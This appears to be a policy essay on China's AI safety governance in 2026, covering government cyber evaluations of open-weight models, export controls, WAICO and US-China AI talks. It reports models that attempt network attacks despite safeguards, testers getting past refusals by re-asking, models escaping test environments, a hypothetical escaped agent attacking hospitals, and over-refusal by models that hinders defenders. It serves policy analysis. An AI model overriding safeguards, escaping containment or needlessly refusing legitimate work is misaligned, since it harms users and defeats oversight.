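By 2026 the main question was how well Chinese models could hack. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. It found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's comparable models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

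The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights. The table shows the results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser (overall score) | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
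| Flaws on which the model gained full control to run its own code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. It could therefore attack a small, badly defended company by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route to the end that was built in deliberately. In 2025, a team including Shanghai AI Lab had built a benchmark with real defences, and none of the seven models it tested could get past them. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the governments to a small set of tests.

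The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks during the evaluation, a result that did not depend on how good it was at hacking. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers had switched off their system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Moonshot later released K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

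### Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance in 2026

The developers changed their conduct somewhat in the second half of 2026, after both Chinese and American models got around the limits of their test environments.

**Z.ai** announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with one of its GLM models, giving maintainers a chance to fix them before everyone had the newest model. It also conceded that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. Concordia AI called this a staged release. It is the closest any Chinese Seoul signatory has come to adjusting a release to a model's dangers, but it is hard to judge because Z.ai has not published the level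 of hacking ability that triggers the delay.

The weights have since appeared on Hugging Face. In a discussion there titled *More refusals than 5.2*, a user complained that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than its predecessor, in exactly Claude's wording. The user guessed that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's answers. If so, some of the model's caution may be unintended, but one user's complaint is weak evidence for this.

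**Moonshot** went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking data from the training text and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping the model's general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

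Filtering training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can quickly train away refusals but have to supply the missing knowledge to undo filtering. Moonshot announced the curbs about a week after the government proposed export controls on hacking tools. It could not have retrained a model of 3 trillion parameters in a week, so it made the decision before the proposal was public, though companies may have known about the proposal in advance.

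**ByteDance** set up a department for model alignment and "preparedness" that October in Seed, its AI research unit. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed was recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. It also planned to have outside institutions check its work. The department's work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. VOV's Vietnamese report *ByteDance thành lập bộ phận chuyên trách an toàn AI* describes Seed as the first frontier lab in China with a separate safety and alignment department. Other Chinese model teams had mostly folded this work into their companies' general compliance systems.

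That is a fair comment on the alliance's commitments, in which 17 companies had promised safety teams almost two years earlier. It also matches what Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to their *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese labs generally treated safety as a legal obligation, found the existing rules burdensome and gave little priority to loss of control. Several people there argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a lab short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but it comes from companies that want the chips, and even a lab with little computing power decides how to divide it. ByteDance's promise of computing power for its safety researchers will be a good test if the company publishes how much they received.

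### For and against open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the value of their other safety measures depends partly on whether those measures still work once the weights are public. Developers have commercial reasons to publish. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity, and open weights let other companies host the model, as Scientific American explained. Beijing also has reasons to favor open weights. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points out that open models create a wider market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

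There are also good safety arguments for openness. UK AISI, which tests these models for dangers, uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Organisations can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and nobody can later change or withdraw the model. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

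The case against open weights starts from the problem TC260 described in its Framework, that a developer cannot repair every copy of an open model. It also cannot watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model once the weights are out. Özcan and her co-authors found thousands of "uncensored" versions of open models on Hugging Face, whose makers had deliberately removed every safeguard. The problem gets worse as the gap between open and closed models narrows. UK AISI measured that gap at four to seven months, which is the time defenders with access to the best closed models have to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar ability without safeguards. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that open-weight dominance could bring "full AI communism". His employer sells closed models, and the phrase seems to express an economic objection more than a safety one.

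The two sides disagree most about what to compare an open model with. Moonshot's stated policy is to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Almost any Chinese release would meet this standard, since the best closed models are ahead. But criminals cannot use those models freely, because the developers filter requests and ban users. It is fairer to compare an open model with what criminals could already download. Kimi K3 did add something by that standard, because it beat GLM-5.2, the previous strongest open model, on both tests.

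The Hugging Face case supports the argument for openness. It also shows that a model's refusal can hurt a defender as much as an attacker. A developer could address this by giving vetted defenders access to a less restricted closed model, but small organisations without the right contacts, which Moonshot says it wants to help, would probably find such access hard to get.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments start from detailed evidence of how people deploy these models. This is sensible but difficult, because the makers of an open model cannot see what most of its users do.

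### The draft export controls

Chinese officials had also begun to have doubts. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including possibly barring public release, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. At the Shanghai conference the same month, lab leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. They may not have known about the talks, or the ministry may have wanted something narrower than a general ban.

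On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and MOST published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, that they would either ban from export or allow out only under licence. The table draws on the lists in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, and *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by Colville.

| Treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Banned from export | AI that writes and disguises malicious code above set success rates; models trained on "core data", whose leak would do especially serious harm; top agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure; some deepfake checks on data crossing the border |
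| Export needs a licence | The core technology of frontier models; tools that find software vulnerabilities; models trained on less sensitive "important data"; chip designs; technology for large computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Open-source release of technology that would otherwise need a licence |
| No licence | Anything already public; foreigners' use of a model through an app or programming interface |

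ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model counts as frontier if it meets any one of three tests. The first is training with at least 10^26 computing operations, but no Chinese model had reached a quarter of that by October. The second is a size of at least two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models exceed. The third is a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety or other qualities.

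Because of that last test, one of the world's ten safest models would need a licence, while a more dangerous model would not if it were outside every top ten and below the other two limits. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep valuable technology in China, and ChinaTalk's writers count the rules on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. A commerce ministry spokesperson also gave safety reasons, including attacks on infrastructure and the need to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

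The safety reasons fit the banned group better. Colville's list for AI with strong hacking abilities includes escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replication, which the 2025 chatbot standard left out. The draft would stop a company from sending such technology abroad, but not from building it or using it in China.

Colville expects open-source releases to continue, with the ministries monitoring them more than obstructing them. The delay from an automatic licence will depend on the procedure, which does not exist yet for technology. For goods, it usually takes ten working days. Even a quick licence would give officials a way to delay a release, and Colville thinks the wording is loose enough to cover almost any leading open-source technology. His example is DeepInfer, a program for running models more cheaply, which DeepSeek released four days after the draft. A company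 can avoid the size limit by building a model with just under two trillion parameters, or avoid the rules altogether by publishing before they are final.

Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal. Until the list takes effect, exporters must register these technologies with the commerce ministry before sending them abroad. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk's writers suspect this question refers to open-source releases.

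## 2023 to 2026: China in international talks on AI safety

Export controls may let Beijing decide which Chinese models leave the country, but China needs agreements with other governments to deal with dangerous models built elsewhere. Its diplomats want states to make the rules, with the United Nations at the centre, but China has been more flexible in practice. Since 2023 it has signed a declaration at a British summit, launched in Paris a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, founded an international organisation in Shanghai and opened talks with Washington.

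### A Chinese initiative and a British summit

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Its safety provisions are fairly concrete for a diplomatic text. It calls on governments to test AI systems and manage them according to their level of risk, and on developers to make them more explainable and predictable, allow others to review and trace them, and keep them always under human control. MOST's Ethical Norms had already required human control in 2021.

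Much of the rest of the initiative concerns sovereignty. It calls on suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they sell AI, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's politics. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American chip restrictions. China proposed discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. The initiative encourages "multiple stakeholders" to take part but gives non-governmental participants no defined role.

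A few weeks later China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government's decision to invite China caused considerable controversy. China joined the European Union and 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. It also mentioned problems of control when a system does not follow human intentions. China signed this warning about loss of control more than two years before Xi used the phrase about AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of China's safety institute to the summit.

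The signatories agreed only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, so no government had to change its rules. On the second day, Britain met a smaller group of governments and companies to agree on testing new models. China, which had joined in the warning, was not in that group.

### Geneva, the UN and unofficial talks

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

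China and the United States made more progress elsewhere. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI systems, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

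Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call "Track Two" and which think tanks or universities usually run, helped to prepare that agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in such meetings, credits "years of quiet dialogue" with making the nuclear agreement possible, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Participants have a reason to overrate their own meetings, but Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in Biden's National Security Council, describes a similar case from the government side. After China cut off military contacts in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to try out ideas for restoring them, then negotiated through formal channels.

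The meetings work partly because nobody has to agree to anything in public. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told KPBS that this lets people talk more candidly about sensitive subjects. It also means outsiders cannot judge what most of the meetings achieve.

### How China got a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and several Chinese experts soon wanted China to have one too. At a BAAI conference in Beijing in June 2024, the physicist and AI risk campaigner Max Tegmark prompted a discussion of the idea, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. That month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

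For the rest of the year it was unclear which body would speak for China. Singer and colleagues describe rival groups setting up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. That October, a survey of "Chinese AISI counterparts" covered several bodies with overlapping work because no official institute existed. Zeng had given a clue in September, when one of his slides at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later took charge of a separate institute for the city of Beijing.

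China launched CnAISDA, its national AI safety body, in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan leads, and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the event. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA as the equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. In a newspaper article that week, Fu disagreed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about publishing powerful models. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but defended the release policy of China's leading companies, arguing that openness makes models' problems easier to find.

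### Who belongs to CnAISDA

CnAISDA brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and institutes under MIIT. Its members include:

- *Tsinghua University*, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses;
- *BAAI*, the Beijing institute behind the 2019 Beijing AI Principles;
- *Shanghai AI Lab*, which wrote the framework of red and yellow lines for frontier risks;
- *CAICT*, which tests Chinese companies' models;
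- *CCID*, another MIIT institute, which helps to run more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association.

Unlike the others, CCID has little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development so that the safety specialists do not dominate.

The prominent people in CnAISDA are Andrew Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu, although its website does not mention Fu. Most have spoken strongly about extreme risks. In July 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. They probably want CnAISDA to reduce such risks. The government may support them for different reasons, and Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted a place in international discussions.

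CnAISDA made its debut abroad, and its website was apparently available only in English. In June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but nobody has explained which department gave it or what it consists of. Singer and colleagues think the department may be the NDRC, China's economic planning agency.

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The proposals it circulated in Paris also differ by language. In the English version, governments and scientists would "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but does not mention thresholds. That makes it the weaker request, because outsiders can hold a country or company to a threshold.

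Both versions demand that the international community have the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models, which is further than most Chinese official documents go. Taken literally, this would apply to open-weight models, which Fu was defending at the same time.

### Why a network?

The simplest explanation for the network is the rivalry among institutions in 2024. Choosing one institution would have disappointed several others, some with powerful backers. A network included them all and let the leadership put off deciding who should be responsible for frontier AI. It also avoided creating a new regulator that could slow Chinese companies just as the success of DeepSeek's R1 had encouraged the government to promote AI.

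China could also point to Canada, France and India, which had each given the work of an AI safety institute to a group of existing institutions. But France and India had not mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes, whereas CnAISDA's founders returned to the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first ones.

China probably also decided against a new agency because it would have had to fit around the CAC, which already decides whether chatbots can launch. No Chinese official is known to have given this reason.

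The British institute is the clearest contrast. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of a government department | A network, "established with government support" |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, by mid-2025 | No separate staff or budget visible in mid-2025 |
| Testing of models | Its own staff test them, including Chinese ones | Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab do their own tests |
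| Research | Develops tests and studies "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe | Left to members |
| International work | One task among several | The main task |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, so they differ mainly in what they know. British officials can ask their own specialists how well a model can hack and publish the answer, as they did with Kimi K3. Chinese officials would have to ask one of several institutes, and the most active, CAICT, usually publishes results without naming the models.

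Unlike Britain, China has a regulator, the CAC, that controls AI launches. If the government gave CnAISDA's specialists a say in launch decisions, China's system could become stricter than Britain's without a new institute.

### Finding partners

CnAISDA had trouble finding foreign partners. China was not a member of the international network of safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The US government later put BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which made CnAISDA an awkward partner for American officials.

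Other countries were more open to working with China. The British institute had contacted Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. China also signed the Paris summit's closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. By then, China was discussing AI outside the UN as well.

### The Action Plan and the organisation in Shanghai

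In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang took two proposals to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, including a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The full text published by Xinhua, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI in its preamble as a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. On safety, it asks governments to assess risks promptly, grade systems by danger, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. These requests resemble TC260's domestic Framework. They make up one point of the plan, alongside others on infrastructure, data, energy and industry, and are not binding on governments.

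Li's other proposal was for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi told the conference that WAICO's creation was China's answer to the call of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

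Safety seems to be a small part of WAICO's role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Russian business site Klerk.ru adds joint research, the coordination of national strategies and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Neither list includes testing frontier models, investigating accidents or setting limits on what developers may build. WAICO might still help with safety if its standards covered, for example, emergency shutdown.

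The 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization were twelve Asian countries including China, ten African countries, four Latin American countries, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. The full list, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, does not include any European Union member, the United States, Britain, Japan or India. Another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, a copy of a Chinese government notice.

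China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. His remarks, which Yicai published, show that officials were still setting up the organisation. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Some Russian reports say the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but that date seems to apply only to Russia's own acceptance. WAICO therefore has a legal basis, a headquarters city and a growing membership, but no public record of work on safety.

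Observers also disagree about how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called it a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". But the founders committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions are right, because China asks everyone else to treat the UN as the main forum while it builds a separate one that it hosts and in which it is by far the strongest AI power. Western governments do something similar when they praise the UN and do the detailed work at the OECD or the G7.

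### The Beijing summit and the trade talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Guo confirmed this four days later, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals or terrorists, according to an AFP report reproduced in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

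Keeping AI tools like these from criminals is an easier subject than most, because neither government wants criminals to have them. It still touches on a disagreement over open-weight models. American companies can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but non-state actors can get an open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it. A serious protocol would therefore require more of Chinese companies, which release more open-weight models, than of American ones.

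Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the talks to cover more than the 2024 talks had, including AI's effect on youth employment. Sun thought that keeping the dispute over advanced chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But the governments held the first session in the United States in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils were on the same agenda.

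One advantage of this arrangement over Geneva was that Bessent had Trump's attention. But safety can become something to trade. A government may offer a vague promise on AI to get lower tariffs, or cancel the whole meeting out of anger about chips. Relations were already poor in the weeks before the September summit, when the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers and threatened sanctions.

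The two sides also disagreed about who wanted the talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to the partnerships China had just made through WAICO. These claims were partly meant for a domestic audience, but they gave Chinese negotiators a reason to wait for American concessions.

### What the autumn meetings settled

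Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In earlier talks, they had considered a way to notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

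In a November speech, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue was on "SI", or superintelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability.

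If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American hospitals, American officials might mistake this for a deliberate Chinese attack and retaliate. With a channel between the two governments, a quick message from Beijing could prevent that and give both sides a better chance of stopping the agent. But Chinese officials would have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it, and American officials would have to believe them.

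By 17 November, with that month's round of talks still due, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, officials may keep quiet about a borderline incident, because reporting it would be embarrassing and no rule would require it.

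Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that week. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In a Reuters interview report, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement covered "any military decisions" at one point and "major" military actions at another. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow software to choose every target after a person approves the start of an operation.

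The governments left the understanding out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, welcomed the understanding but wanted clear rules on which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure may just follow the machine's advice. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer, since both sides know what a decision to use a nuclear weapon is.

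Bessent did not expect any of this to reduce the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

### China's answer to the slowdown calls

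In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other American executives urged a slowdown. Beijing rejected the idea, and Bessent's remark helps explain why. Guo Jiakun wanted safeguards under the UN instead, and state media called the proposed slowdown a ploy to preserve American dominance.

Chinese suspicion of calls to stop AI development has some basis. The best Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones, so if everybody stopped, the Americans would stay ahead. Anthropic has also supported restrictions on chip sales to China. To Beijing, it can look as if the same people want to deny China the chips and then ask it to wait.

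The objection is weaker against the executives' reasons than against the terms of a deal. They were proposing limits that would apply to their own companies, reducing their revenue and weakening their positions against one another. The danger they described would also be the same whoever described it, and China's own scientists had made the same argument since 2023. Beijing could have answered with its own proposal, such as a limit that left room for Chinese companies to catch up, or equal testing rules combined with access to chips, but it is not known to have done so.

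The UN would struggle to provide the safeguards Guo asked for, at least soon. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a forum for discussion. Iran's proposals there included a regional AI academy, a fund for start-ups and a digital free zone, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Countries with no frontier laboratory have good reasons to ask for such things, but these proposals would not help to stop an escaped model.

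Washington also opposes international control. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Beijing can therefore call for strong UN rules with little risk of having to obey them, so its proposal is poor evidence of how much it would give up for safety. The proposal could still be sincere, because China had been asking for a UN institution since 2023, before anyone was pressing it to slow down.

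### Critics and poorer countries

Critics of China's approach say that a process among states excludes the people most likely to object. Governments signed WAICO's founding agreement, and countries can join whatever their political system or values, according to Tehran Times. Its founders include Belarus and Myanmar, whose governments imprison their opponents. A Belarusian campaigner against police face recognition would have to rely on the Belarusian government to raise the complaint.

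China and many poorer countries reply that Western-led forums exclude entire countries, and membership figures support this. In 2024 a UN advisory body that included Zeng found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Three African countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, while ten were among WAICO's 29 founders. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

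Western forums have not always treated critics well either. Britain invited research groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute to the Bletchley summit, but the hosts chose the guests and only governments issued the declaration. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that big technology companies had too much influence over the summit. Still, the organisations that signed it did not have to fear the British government. Chinese participants in the summit included Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

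The complaints about excluding countries and excluding independent critics are both justified, but the first problem is easier to correct. A host can invite another country, as Britain invited China. A body of states can admit independent critics only if its members agree, and the members with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Excluding critics matters for safety because governments and companies often keep failures quiet. Journalists and human rights researchers, for example, exposed Megvii's links to the police in Xinjiang.

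Many poorer countries will rely on open Chinese models and have no laboratory that could test them. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Using some of those places to teach people to test models would do more for safety in those countries than another declaration. The published plans do not show how many places will teach testing.

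The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out other governments and independent researchers. That is reasonable for an emergency channel, because two governments trying to prevent a war need to speak quickly and in private. The same reason does not apply to the exchange on testing methods. Singapore and Britain have already worked with Chinese or American testers, and independent researchers could check whether a method works before the two governments rely on it.
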